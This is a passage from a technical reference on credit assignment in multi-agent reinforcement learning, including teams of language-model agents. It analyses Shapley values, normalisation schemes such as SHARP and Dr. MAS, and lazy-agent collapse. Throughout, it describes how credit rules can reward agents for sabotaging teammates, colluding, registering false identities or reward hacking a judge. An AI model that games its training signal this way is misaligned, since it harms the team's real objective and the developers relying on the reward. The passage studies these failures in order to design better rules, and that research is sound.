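In this literature, collusion means several players acting as one, which is the reverse of splitting. A rule that punishes splitting may therefore reward collusion. In the vote with a quota of five, the two one-vote parties have a combined Shapley value of 1/6. If they merge, the merged party's value is 1/3.

Collusion can also leave the colluders worse off under the Shapley value. In *Collusion Properties of Values*, Haller (1994) considers agreements in which one player acts for another, and finds weighted majority games where this lowers the pair's combined Shapley value. By contrast, Haller shows that such agreements never change the pair's combined Banzhaf value.

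Mazorra Roig proves a trilemma. Apart from a rule that pays nobody anything, no rule is symmetric, resistant to all false-name manipulations and resistant to collusion by groups of any size. The idea fits in a three-player example, simplified here from the published proof:

1. If a group can gain neither by splitting nor by merging, its total must be the same whether it plays as one player or several.
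2. Suppose three players are all necessary for a reward of 1. By symmetry, each gets the same credit, x.
3. If two of them merge, the merged player must get 2x. The game now has two necessary players, so by symmetry the other one gets 2x as well.
4. If these two merge, the single remaining player must get 4x.
5. If all three had merged at once, the single player would have had to get 3x. So 4x = 3x, and x must be 0.

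The Banzhaf value is symmetric, and two players neither gain nor lose by merging, but three players can gain. For example, three players with raw values of 1/4 each have a total of 3/4, but can merge into one player with a value of 1. Mazorra Roig gives up resistance to collusion because, in an anonymous system, creating false names is easier than reaching agreements. In a team of agents with fixed identities, it would make more sense to keep resistance to collusion and give up resistance to false names.

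Van den Brink (2012) proves in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* that, even without symmetry, no rule satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and collusion neutrality together. Collusion neutrality means that collusion leaves the colluding players' total payoff unchanged. The paper also shows that any efficient, collusion-neutral and linear rule must divide v(N) in proportions fixed in advance. Such a rule ignores the players' contributions, so it is much closer to ordinary training on a shared reward than to credit assignment.

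The conflict can disappear when only some players can communicate with each other. Park and Ju (2016) show that if only connected groups can cooperate or collude, a rule can have all three properties exactly when the communication network is a tree, meaning it is connected and has no loops. A planner and workers who communicate only with the planner form such a network. One possible rule gives each worker what it could earn alone and the planner everything else. If the workers can't earn anything without the planner, the planner gets the whole reward, which would prevent gains from collusion but give the workers no training signal.

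Credits alone may not reveal that agents have changed how they work together. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) studies semivalues, a family of rules that weight marginal contributions by coalition size and that include the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Under any of these rules, four agents can change which of them generate value together without changing anyone's credit. Suppose agents 1 and 3 earn 1 as a pair, and so do agents 2 and 4. If they switch partners, so that 1 works with 2 and 3 works with 4, everyone's credit is still 1/2. The team reward is also unchanged, so the switch is not exploitation in itself, but someone monitoring only the full team's reward and the credits would miss it.

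### What carries over to teams of agents

In most of the teams described earlier, an agent can't change the list of players. A StarCraft marine can't register as two marines, and the algorithm decides which outputs belong to which agent. An agent could still learn to do a teammate's job, which would change the coalition values but not the list.

A language-model planner that creates its own workers can change the list of agents that share the credit. It gains from this only if its decision to create a worker is also trained on the new worker's credit. Suppose agents A and B are both necessary, so each gets 1/2, and A creates a helper to do half of its job. A, B and the helper then get 1/3 each. If A trains on the sum of its own credit and the helper's, its credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A trains only on its own share, its credit falls to 1/3, so it has a reason to do the whole job itself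 even when a helper would be useful. SHARP's planner can't gain by adding workers with the same credit, because SHARP averages the workers' credit.

The choice of players can also create the problem. If a method treated each message as a separate player and trained the sender on the total credit for its messages, an agent could gain by splitting one necessary message into two. Yang and colleagues' method avoids this because it treats agents as the players. In effect, it groups messages by their true owner, the only kind of grouping that stopped every false-name attack in the data-market experiment.

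Developers who train a whole team can usually do the same, because they know which policy produced each output. The data-market problem returns in an open system, where outside organisations supply agents and collect their credit. Burnat and Davidson point out that identical submissions from two agents look the same whether the agents belong to one organisation or two.

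## What normalisation changes and what it leaves alone

Training algorithms usually shift or rescale credits before using them, mainly to keep the updates to a manageable size. "Normalisation" can mean any of these steps, such as dividing by the team's total, subtracting the teammates' average or dividing by an agent's own standard deviation. Some kinds of normalisation leave the gain from exploitation unchanged, and others increase it.

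Two earlier examples can serve as tests. In both, Shapley credit gives robot A a reason to do something that lowers the team reward.

| A's choice | A's credit | B's credit | Team reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Working alone | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Cooperation | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lasting suppression of B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

To prevent the exploitation, a normalisation would have to make A prefer the relay to working alone and prefer cooperation to suppression. The calculations with these robots are original to this reference.

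### Shares of the total

Yang and colleagues divide each agent's Shapley value by the team's score to get a credit ratio, then multiply that ratio by the same score to get the agent's reward. The two steps cancel out, so A still gets 5 or 7 in the first example and 5 or 6 in the second. They include the ratio for interpretability and note that the final reward equals the Shapley value.

The division and multiplication cancel only if both use the same total. The paper gives two denominators for the ratio, the sum of the credits and the team's score, and these differ if a team of stand-ins earns something. Suppose the stand-ins earn 2 in the relay example, so that a robot on relay duty also earns 2 without its partner. The credits then add up to 2 less than the team reward, and A's raw credit is 4 for the relay and 5 for working alone. Dividing by the sum of the credits and multiplying by the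 team reward raises these to 5 and 6.67, which makes working alone more attractive.

Training on the ratio itself would be much worse. A's share of the total rises from 0.5 in the relay to 7/8 = 0.875 when it works alone, and from 0.5 to 1 with suppression. These are increases of 75% and 100%, compared with 40% and 20% for its raw credit, because the total shrinks at the same time. The shares always add up to 1, so they don't show whether the team earned 10 or 1.

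Normalising credit into shares also removes protection that the Shapley value provides. When A blocks B only temporarily, so that B would recover without A, A's Shapley credit falls from 5 to 3, but its share stays at 0.5 because the team reward falls from 10 to 6. If each robot instead earns 4 alone and they earn 10 together, A lowers its credit from 5 to 4 by permanently disabling B, but raises its share from 0.5 to 1.

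This matters for the small models that Yang and colleagues propose to replace most replays, because those models would predict credit ratios. Without the final multiplication by the team's score, the agents would train on shares. Rescaled Banzhaf values have a similar flaw, because the rescaling also divides by a sum that the agent can influence.

Yang and colleagues also allow each episode to be rescaled so that the largest message reward falls within a target range. They point out that this keeps the proportions between rewards, but that holds only within an episode, and learning depends on comparisons between episodes. If each robot sends one message and the largest reward always becomes 1, A gets 1 for all four choices in the table, so rescaling removes its reason to work alone without giving it a reason to relay.

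### Subtracting the teammates' average

Another option is to subtract the team's average credit in the same episode, which shows which robots contributed more than their teammates. In the relay, A gets 5 − 5 = 0, and when it works alone, it gets 7 − 4 = 3. Cooperation and suppression also give A 0 and 3, respectively. The adjusted credits add up to zero, so A can gain only what B loses, even though the two robots share a goal.

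For two agents, the adjusted credit of A is

½[v(A) + v(AB) − v(B)] − ½v(AB) = ½[v(A) − v(B)]

Subtracting the average credit removes the team reward, v(AB). The same happens in a team of any size, because Shapley's formula gives v(N) a weight of 1/n in every agent's credit and the average credit is v(N)/n. This was the only term that depended on what the team actually earned, and the remaining terms come from coalitions that never operate. For example, if A blocks B temporarily, A's adjusted credit is 0, the same as if A had cooperated, so the penalty for this kind of sabotage disappears again.

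Subtracting the robots' average credit can misalign a credit rule that was aligned with the team reward. Leave-one-out credit gives each robot 10 for the relay, and gives A 8 and B 2 when A works alone. Subtracting the average leaves A with 0 for the relay and 3 for working alone.

If all agents train on the same team reward, subtracting the teammates' average leaves every agent with a reward of 0 and nothing to learn from. A developer would soon notice that, but with Shapley or leave-one-out credit, training continues and the mistake is much harder to see.

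### Comparing an agent with itself

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, instead compares each agent with its own results on the same question. It adds up the agent's three kinds of reward in each episode, then standardises the total by subtracting the agent's mean total over the episodes on that question and dividing by the standard deviation of those totals. This provably doesn't change which choice the agent prefers on that question.

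Let x₁ and x₂ be A's credits for two choices. Suppose the normalisation replaces every credit x with (x − b)/a, where a is positive and both a and b are the same for the two choices. The difference between the new credits is

(x₁ − b)/a − (x₂ − b)/a = (x₁ − x₂)/a

which has the same sign as x₁ − x₂, so A ranks the choices as before. If the credits depend partly on luck, the same argument works for their averages. An algorithm that adjusts A's policy in the direction of higher credit moves it in the same direction, with steps 1/a times as long.

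The Nash equilibria stay the same even if each agent has its own a and b, because finding an equilibrium never involves comparing one agent's reward with another's. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both robots would therefore still work alone.

The proof also shows why shares and teammates' averages change the incentives. It requires a and b to be the same for both of A's choices, but the team's total and its average credit depend on what A does. A similar condition keeps difference utilities aligned with the team reward.

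In SHARP, a and b come from the sampled episodes and change between updates. They are fixed within each group of episodes, so an episode with a higher reward always gets a higher standardised reward. In the earlier masking example, A would still have an incentive to spoil B's subtask if the same odds apply to every question.

### How standardising changes the size of updates

If A tries both choices equally often and nothing else varies, standardising turns credits of 5 and 7 into −1 and +1. Credits of 5 and 6, or even 5 and 5.01, also become −1 and +1.

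Rare choices stand out even more. Suppose A relays in seven out of eight episodes and works alone in one. The mean credit is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so each relay episode gets −0.38 and the solo episode gets +2.65. The solo episode would get +2.65 however small the gain was. Standardising can therefore help an agent learn a minor exploit faster after finding it by accident. In real training, other differences between episodes would usually increase the standard deviation and weaken this effect.

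If A already works alone in every episode, all its credits are equal and standardising turns them into 0. A then has nothing to learn from until it explores again. SHARP adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the standardised credits are still 0.

Normalisation can change how an agent's choices rank when the agent uses one habit across several questions, because each question has its own standard deviation. Suppose the relay earns agent A 4 more credits than working alone on one question, while working alone earns 1 more on each of two others. Over all three questions, the relay is ahead by 2. If A tries both equally often on each question and nothing else varies, standardising turns every gap into 2. Working alone is then ahead by 2 overall, because it is better on two of the three questions. With other numbers, the change could instead favour the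 relay.

SHARP uses one model for every role, so dividing by each role's own standard deviation similarly changes how much the planner's and the workers' updates count when the algorithm adds them up. The workers' statistics can also be unreliable, because the fourth worker exists only in episodes where the planner called at least four, and its subtask may differ between episodes. If only one episode in the group has a fourth worker, that worker's reward equals its own mean, and it learns nothing from the episode.

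*Who Deserves the Reward?* links this normalisation to stable training. Over 180 training steps, SHARP's accuracy on GAIA-text rose steadily, while the results of MATPO and of a single agent trained with GRPO fluctuated. The paper attributes the difference to explicit credit, but its ablations remove parts of the credit and never the normalisation, so it can't show whether the credit or the normalisation made training stable.

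### Why separate statistics steady the training

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested agent-wise normalisation in *Dr. MAS*. Their agents all train on the same team reward, with no Shapley credit. Ordinary GRPO standardises this reward with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole group of attempts at a question. Dr. MAS instead calculates separate statistics for each agent, using only the attempts it took part in. If an agent acts three times in an attempt, that attempt counts three times in the agent's statistics.

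In one of their teams, a verifier decides whether to call a search agent before an answer agent replies. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the team attempts a question five times, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Only the fourth attempt fails, and it is also the only one in which the verifier calls the search agent. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2 for its output, with no successful attempt to offset this. Yet the verifier may have called it only because the attempt was already going badly. If the search agent's reward is instead normalised with the agent's own statistics, the reward equals the mean and the agent gets 0.

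Feng and colleagues derive a formula for the average squared size of agent k's gradient, which is the adjustment that the training algorithm makes to the agent's policy. Leaving out a correction term that they found to be usually small, the reward statistics multiply it by

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group, and μₖ and σₖ are those for agent k. The factor is large if the agent's rewards are far from the group's mean or vary much more than the group's. In the example it is 0.64/0.16 = 4. With separate statistics it is 1, as long as the agent's rewards vary at all.

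The paper also proves that the gradients grow without limit if this factor does. But under the paper's definitions, the factor can't exceed N − 1 in a group of N attempts, because no number in a set of N can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the set's mean. Feng and colleagues used groups of five for search and eight for mathematics, which limits the factor to 4 and 7, and the gradient itself to about 2 and 2.6 times its normal size. Much larger spikes need a further cause, such as the correction term or a policy that earlier large updates have made erratic.

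The measured gradients behaved as the theory predicts. In training runs with three separate three-billion-parameter models, ordinary GRPO produced frequent gradient spikes, the largest of them in the search agent. With separate statistics for each agent, all three agents' gradients were smaller and much smoother.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several benchmarks with 16 attempts per question. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes a solution, and a verifier accepts it or sends it back for another try.

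| Task and model size | Agents' models | Single agent | Team, common statistics | Team, separate statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | Shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | Separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | Shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | Separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | Shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
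| Search, 3 billion | Separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | Shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7 billion | Separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Separate statistics helped in all eight comparisons. The paper's headline gains, 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for search, are relative improvements. Most of the search gain comes from the last row, without which it would be about 4.8%.

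In the last row, the team trained with common statistics learned to stop calling its search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the large gradients. No agent could have gained credit from this, because they all received the same reward and all did worse. The proof above also shows that common and separate statistics give an agent the same preferences on any one question. The difference was in the size and noise of the updates, so normalisation can change which agents a team uses even when it doesn't change their incentives.

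Feng and colleagues also changed the mean and the standard deviation one at a time in this setting. Accuracy was 28.0% when the agents shared both statistics, 39.1% with only the mean separate, 42.9% with only the standard deviation separate, and 43.8% with both separate. They suggest that the agents' rewards differ more in spread than in average. Since the comparison starts from a team that had collapsed, it is better evidence about what prevents a collapse than about what improves a healthy team.

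The paper lists credit assignment across agents among the problems it leaves unsolved. Zhang draws a similar distinction in a survey of language-model teams, which says that SHARP's marginal credit addresses lazy agents and Dr. MAS addresses a "related gradient pathology". When a team trains on Shapley credit, agent-wise normalisation should make learning steadier, including the learning of any exploitation that the credit rewards.

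### Dividing by the number of turns

One common normalisation uses the length of the agents' conversation, which the agents control directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that this normalisation can contribute to lazy agents. They studied ReMA, an existing framework in which a meta-thinking agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two agents take turns and share one model with different prompts. Both train on whether the final answer is correct.

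In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent accounted for the two Ls but not the second E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent left its turn blank and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

ReMA's training divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation, T, so that long conversations don't dominate the updates. Zhang and colleagues compare a short and a long conversation that begin identically and earn the same final reward. If the turn where they first differ contributes Z before the division, it contributes Z/T afterwards. Under their theorem, the short conversation has the larger effect on training unless Z is larger in the long one by a factor of at least the ratio of the long length to the short length. With equal Z, a turn in a two-turn conversation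 counts twice as much as one in a four-turn conversation.

They conclude that training favours short conversations whether the advantage (the standardised reward) is positive or negative, arguing that the short conversation receives a smaller penalty when it is negative. The claim about negative advantages contradicts their own formula. If the advantage is −1 for both conversations, the short one gets −1/2 and the long one −1/4, so the short one is penalised more. The theorem therefore predicts a preference for short conversations only when the advantage is positive.

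This can still be enough to favour the worse option. In a calculation made for this reference, a quarter of the attempts open with a good plan, and all the other attempts fail. After the good plan, a two-turn conversation succeeds 60% of the time and a four-turn conversation 90%. The agents choose each length equally often. The mean reward over all attempts is 0.19.

| After the good plan | Success rate | Success rate minus mean | After dividing by the number of turns |
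| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two turns | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Four turns | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Training favours the four-turn conversation without the division, but the less accurate two-turn one with it. If every attempt used the good plan, the mean would be 0.75, the short conversation would have a negative advantage, and training would favour the long one even after the division. The bias is therefore most harmful while success is still rare. Zhang and colleagues also consider the early stage critical. They found that during the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies consistently had fewer turns than the others.

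T takes the place of a in the proof, but it differs between the agent's two choices because the agents can change it by stopping early. Here both agents get the same reward, so neither takes credit from the other. However, the normalisation gives the reasoning agent a reason to contribute little when this shortens the conversation, which leaves the meta-thinking agent dominant.

### Measuring the lazy agent's influence

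To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues stop the model from attending to one agent's message and see how much its predictions for the next message change. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and small when the message had little influence. They compare four configurations of a seven-billion-parameter model on the MATH500 benchmark.

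| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | Influence of the two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 75.0 | Both substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Reasoning agent far behind |
| Trained with ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 | Smaller gap, but reasoning agent still below its untrained level |
| Full new method | 78.4 | Both grew during training |

The full method scores 78.6 in the paper's main results. The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three questions out of 500, so it's weak evidence that training with ReMA did harm. The change in influence is stronger evidence. Over the training run, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. After about 150 steps, the team's reward also collapsed to zero. A three-billion-parameter version collapsed after only 20 steps.

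Across seven benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter ReMA team averaged 51.97%, compared with 55.08% for a single agent trained with GRPO and 58.43% for the new method. Adding a second agent therefore lowered the average score under ReMA and raised it under the new method.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving ReMA a separate reward for the quality of each turn, as judged by another model. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking, in which agents learn to raise the judge's scores instead of solving the problem. But their published formula adds this reward to the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's, rather than to the advantage. If they implemented the formula as written, this alone could have destabilised training, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether such rewards can prevent laziness.

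### An influence score with Shapley's name

The new method, Dr. MAMR, changes ReMA in three ways. It drops the division by the number of turns, rewards messages for their influence, and trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and restart when it has gone wrong.

Zhang and colleagues call the influence reward "Shapley-inspired". They calculate it as follows:

1. Find all messages in the sampled conversations that express nearly the same idea, using a numerical measure of similarity.
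2. For each of these messages, remove it from the conversation and record how much this changes the log-probability of the message that actually came next.
3. Average these changes over the whole set.

As printed, the formula gives a negative number when a message makes the next one more likely, so its sign has to be reversed for the reward to encourage influence.

This score resembles leave-one-out credit and is not a Shapley value, because each calculation removes one message from an otherwise complete conversation, and the average runs over similar messages rather than coalitions. It has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out credit. It also measures a message's effect on the next message rather than on the team reward, so a false statement that a teammate copies could score as highly as a true one, and an agent could raise its score by persuading its teammates without helping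 the team.

The method standardises the outcome, the influence and the restart reward separately, then adds them with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. SHARP adds the parts before standardising, which leaves the balance between them unchanged. When influence varies little, standardising it separately magnifies even very slight differences to full scale, though its small weight in the sum limits this danger.

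The restart reward uses the same kind of comparison, but with the final answer. When the answer is correct, the reward is positive if hiding the agent's earlier work makes that answer more likely, and negative if hiding it makes the answer less likely. When the answer is wrong, the signs are the opposite. Zhang and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on conversations with inserted errors and restarts, because it rarely restarted on its own.

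They then removed the three changes one at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent for the seven-billion-parameter model, with ReMA and the single agent for comparison.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
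| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |
| Single agent | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 |

Putting the division back lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, though by only two problems on AIME24 and three on AMC23. Removing the influence reward lowered accuracy at least as much, so the division was probably not the only cause of ReMA's trouble. Zhang and colleagues cite this ablation as evidence that dropping the division reduces laziness without eliminating it. But none of the versions tested drops only the division, and the table lists accuracy rather than influence, so the results don't show how much laziness that change alone would prevent.

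### The operations side by side

The table applies each operation to A's Shapley credit. For standardising, A tries both choices equally often and nothing else varies.

| Operation | Relay → working alone | Cooperation → lasting suppression | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 → 7 | 5 → 6 | Dividing the team reward exactly |
| Divide by the total and multiply back | 5 → 7 | 5 → 6 | Reporting each agent's percentage along the way |
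| Use the share as the reward | 0.5 → 0.875 | 0.5 → 1 | Describing a finished episode, but not training |
| Subtract the teammates' average | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | Ranking teammates, but not training them to cooperate |
| Divide by the largest credit in the episode | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Limiting the size of updates, at the cost of A's signal |
| Standardise over A's own episodes | −1 → +1 | −1 → +1 | Keeping the agents' updates comparable in size |
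| Divide by the number of turns | Depends on the turns each choice takes | Depends on the turns each choice takes | Stopping long conversations from dominating an update |

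## Mixing, caps and other division rules

Rescaling an agent's credits by fixed amounts can't change which choice it prefers, but mixing the credit with the team reward, capping the credit, or using a different rule to divide the reward can. The test cases are again robot A's two temptations. Working alone raises A's Shapley credit from 5 to 7 but lowers the team reward from 10 to 8. Lasting suppression of B raises A's credit from 5 to 6 but lowers the team reward from 10 to 6. The robot and glove calculations are this reference's own.

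### Mixing in the team reward

The simplest mixture trains each agent on

w × team reward + (1 − w) × Shapley credit

where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose a change in A's behaviour raises its credit by g and lowers the team reward by L. A's mixed reward then changes by (1 − w)g − wL, which is negative if

w > g / (g + L)

For working alone, g and L are both 2, so w has to be above 1/2. For suppression, g is 1 and L is 4, so any w above 1/5 is enough.

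The team reward needs more weight when an exploit hurts the team less. When A deleted B's maps, its credit rose from 3 to 4.5 and the team reward fell only from 10 to 9, so w must be above 0.6 to deter the deletion. Duplicating a teammate's work doesn't lower the team reward, so no weight below 1 prevents it. Mixing therefore works only against exploitation that hurts the team, and since developers rarely know g and L in advance, they would have to guess a safe weight.

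Two of the systems described earlier use equal weights. HIS, Ding and colleagues' method, adds the team's value to the Shapley credit. Taken literally, this leaves A indifferent between the relay and working alone. SHARP adds the team reward to leave-one-out credit. In the earlier example where a worker spoiled its teammate's subtask, the worker's credit rose by 0.36 and accuracy fell by 0.24, so SHARP would have needed a weight above 0.6 on the team reward.

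Mixing may also fail to restore cooperation once it has broken down. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each robot could earn 4 alone, a weight above 1/3 on the team reward keeps A in the relay as long as B relays too. But if both already work alone, A's return to the relay would cut its credit from 4 to 2 and leave the team reward at 8. A then does better working alone at any weight below 1, and even the pure team reward gives it no reason to switch.

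### Mixing in equal shares

The other common mixture replaces the full team reward with an equal share of it:

w × v(N)/n + (1 − w) × Shapley credit

The egalitarian Shapley value mixes the Shapley value with an equal split, giving the equal split weight w. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) traces it to work by Joosten in 1996. The rule keeps efficiency, symmetry and linearity but changes the null player axiom: an agent that contributes nothing gets w times an equal share instead of zero. No other rule meets all four conditions. Feys defends it on social grounds, arguing that people who can't contribute may still be entitled to part of what the group produces.

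A now bears only 1/n of the team's loss, so the weight must exceed ng / (ng + L). With two robots, this threshold is 2/3 for working alone and 1/3 for suppression. With ten agents, and the gain and loss both still 2, it is 0.91. Equal shares protect no better than the first mixture, because the two differ only in scale once the weights are converted, but they do keep the credits adding up to the team reward.

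Feys proves that every efficient, symmetric and linear rule for n agents has n − 1 free parameters, one for each coalition size below n. With two agents there is one parameter, so every such rule is a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. The mixture must put a weight of at least two thirds on equal division to keep A in the relay.

The solidarity value, for example, averages the marginal contributions of everyone in a coalition instead of taking only the agent's own. For two agents, it is half Shapley value and half equal division. This prevents the suppression but does not stop agents from working alone. According to Feys, the solidarity value moves towards equal division as the team grows, so it gradually stops distinguishing between agents.

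### The price of mixing

A high weight on the full team reward makes an agent's reward less informative. In the earlier team of ten agents who each add 0 or 1 at random, an agent's Shapley credit is exactly what it added, so none of the variance comes from its teammates. If the full team reward has a weight of 1/5, teammates account for 26% of the variance in the agent's reward. Their share rises to 69% at a weight of 1/2 and to 90% with the pure team reward. A high weight therefore also brings back the lazy agent problem.

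Equal shares create an incentive to free-ride if effort lowers the agent's own payoff. In the earlier effort example, two team members each chose an effort of 1 under Shapley credit. With a weight of 2/3 on equal shares, each keeps only two thirds of what extra effort adds, so each chooses an effort of 2/3 and the surplus falls from 1 to 0.89. The first mixture avoids this because each agent gets the full value of what it adds, but the payments add up to more than the team earned.

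Mixing can also give an agent a reason to leave. When A works alone, it could earn 6 without B, so it needs at least 6 to stay. Its Shapley credit is 7 and an equal share is 4, so equal shares can have a weight of at most 1/3. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) derives the general version of this limit for convex games. But removing A's gain from working alone takes a weight above 2/3, so no weight can both remove that gain and give A enough to stay. An operator who hires agents from outside should probably care about A leaving, but a developer who controls both robots needn't.

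The best experimental evidence on mixing weights comes from agents with individual rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, first trained each agent only on the apples it picked itself. They then had each agent keep a fraction s of its reward and split the rest equally among the others, and lowered s in steps. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents can strip the trees bare, the group's total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some of the seven agents clean a river, the corresponding threshold was between 0.25 and 0.29.

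Converted to the formula above, with an agent's own apples in place of Shapley credit, the threshold weight on equal shares was about 0.8 in Commons Harvest and 0.85 in Clean Up. These weights are high, but Willis and colleagues got slightly better results with them than with a pure team reward, perhaps because some individual signal was left. Agents that had never learned to be selfish needed somewhat less sharing to cooperate, so it seems easier to prevent a bad equilibrium than to escape one. In a third environment, where selfishness did no harm, sharing made the results slightly worse.

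### Caps and floors

A cap limits the credit that one agent can receive. With a cap of 5, A gets 5 whether it joins the relay or works alone, and 5 whether or not it suppresses B. A no longer gains by working alone or suppressing B, but it doesn't lose either, so chance decides what it learns. Even a small weight on the team reward would make cooperation the better choice for A. The cap also leaves part of the reward unassigned, 2 when A works alone and 1 when it suppresses B. That doesn't matter for training, but it does if the credits are payments.

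The cap has to be set at the right level. A cap of 6 would leave half the gain from working alone and all the gain from suppression. A cap of 5 would give the robots no reason to improve the relay. If they improved it until it earned 14, each would have a Shapley value of 7 but still get 5.

Setting the cap at an equal share of the current team reward solves some of these problems. A then gets 5 for the relay and 4 for working alone, and its credit falls from 5 to 3 if it suppresses B. But an agent at the cap is in effect training on an equal share, with the same noise.

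Both caps restrain dominant agents, so neither helps when the exploiting agent is the weaker one. After deleting B's maps, A has a credit of 4.5, which is below the fixed cap and exactly at the equal share. An agent that can register under two names can also collect up to a fixed cap under each.

A floor at zero removes the penalty for harmful agents. Suppose A alone would earn 1, but the team earns 0 whenever B takes part. B's Shapley value is −1/2, and the floor raises it to 0, which is what B would get for doing nothing. If the floor applies to each episode separately, it can reward harm. An action that adds 4 half the time and subtracts 6 the other half lowers the team's return by 1 on average, but with the floor the agent receives an average credit of 2.

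If each robot is guaranteed a credit of at least 3, with any shortfall taken from its teammates, A gets 5 when it works alone and 3 when it suppresses B, so it gains from neither. This protects B from A but removes B's reason to learn. Until B's own credit exceeds 3, it gets 3 whether or not it is useful.

### What an agent could insist on

One can also replace the Shapley value with a division from the core, the set of divisions that give no coalition a reason to leave. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes what each agent contributed, which is the concern of the Shapley value, from what each agent "could insist on", which is the concern of the core. In reinforcement learning, the paper takes stability to mean that no group of agents would rather train on its own.

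A stable division can still give one player everything. In the glove game with one left glove and two right ones, L and R1 could earn 1 together, so a stable division must give them at least 1 between them. That is the whole payoff, so R2 gets nothing. The same argument with L and R2 leaves nothing for R1, so the core gives L everything, while the Shapley value gives it 2/3. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (2025) uses a similar division in a proof, giving one indispensable player the whole payoff and everyone else zero, but states that this is not meant as a way to share real payments.

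The core often contains many divisions, so a credit rule has to choose one. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, does this with the excess of each coalition S:

excess of S = v(S) − total credit of the members of S

A positive excess means that S could do better alone. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It is always unique, and it is in the core if the core isn't empty.

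In the earlier team, planner P earns 6 alone, 10 with worker X, 8 with the less reliable worker Y and 10 with both. P and X can earn all 10 without Y, so a stable division gives Y nothing. P and Y can earn 8 without X, so X gets at most 2. The nucleolus gives X half of that maximum, so P gets 9, X gets 1 and Y gets 0. The Shapley values are 8.33, 1.33 and 0.33, so here too the dominant agent gets more under this stable division than under Shapley.

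For two agents, the nucleolus gives each what it could earn alone and splits the rest equally, as the Shapley value does. A therefore still gets 5 for the relay and 7 for working alone. Any other symmetric rule that picks from the core would have a similar problem, because symmetry gives A 5 in the relay and the core guarantees it at least 6 when it works alone.

In the suppression example, the core is empty while both robots work, since each could earn 6 alone and they have only 10 to divide. A relaxed core lets each coalition receive up to ε less than it could earn on its own. The smallest ε that allows a division is 1, which gives each robot 5. Once A has disabled B, A gets 6, so the payoffs match the Shapley value in both cases.

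### Gloves that lower their owner's credit

With more than two players, a stable division rule such as the nucleolus can reward sabotage more than the Shapley value does. In a market with two left-glove owners and two right-glove owners, both rules give each player 1/2. If one left-glove owner ruins the other left glove, the saboteur's credit rises to 2/3 under the Shapley value and to 1 under the nucleolus.

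Stable division can also reduce an agent's credit when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the first left-glove owner in the same market acquires a second left glove. The team still makes two pairs, and the only coalition whose value rises is this player with both right-glove owners, from 1 to 2. Those three can now make both pairs without the other left-glove owner, who therefore gets 0. But that owner could still make a pair with either right-glove owner, so each right-glove owner must get 1. This leaves nothing for the player with two gloves, whose credit falls from 1/2 to 0, whereas its Shapley value would have risen to 7/12.

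Conversely, a player who starts with two left gloves can raise its nucleolus credit from 0 to 1/2 by throwing one away. This is exploitation because the team earns the same while the right-glove owners lose half their credit.

The example illustrates H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem. As Basteck and Huettner report it, no rule that always picks from the core is coalitionally monotonic. A rule is coalitionally monotonic if an increase in one coalition's value never lowers the credit of any of its members. They also cite a 1974 result by Megiddo that the nucleolus violates an even weaker condition, because a player can lose credit when only the full team's value rises. This is a serious flaw in a training signal, and the Shapley value doesn't have it.

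### CORA

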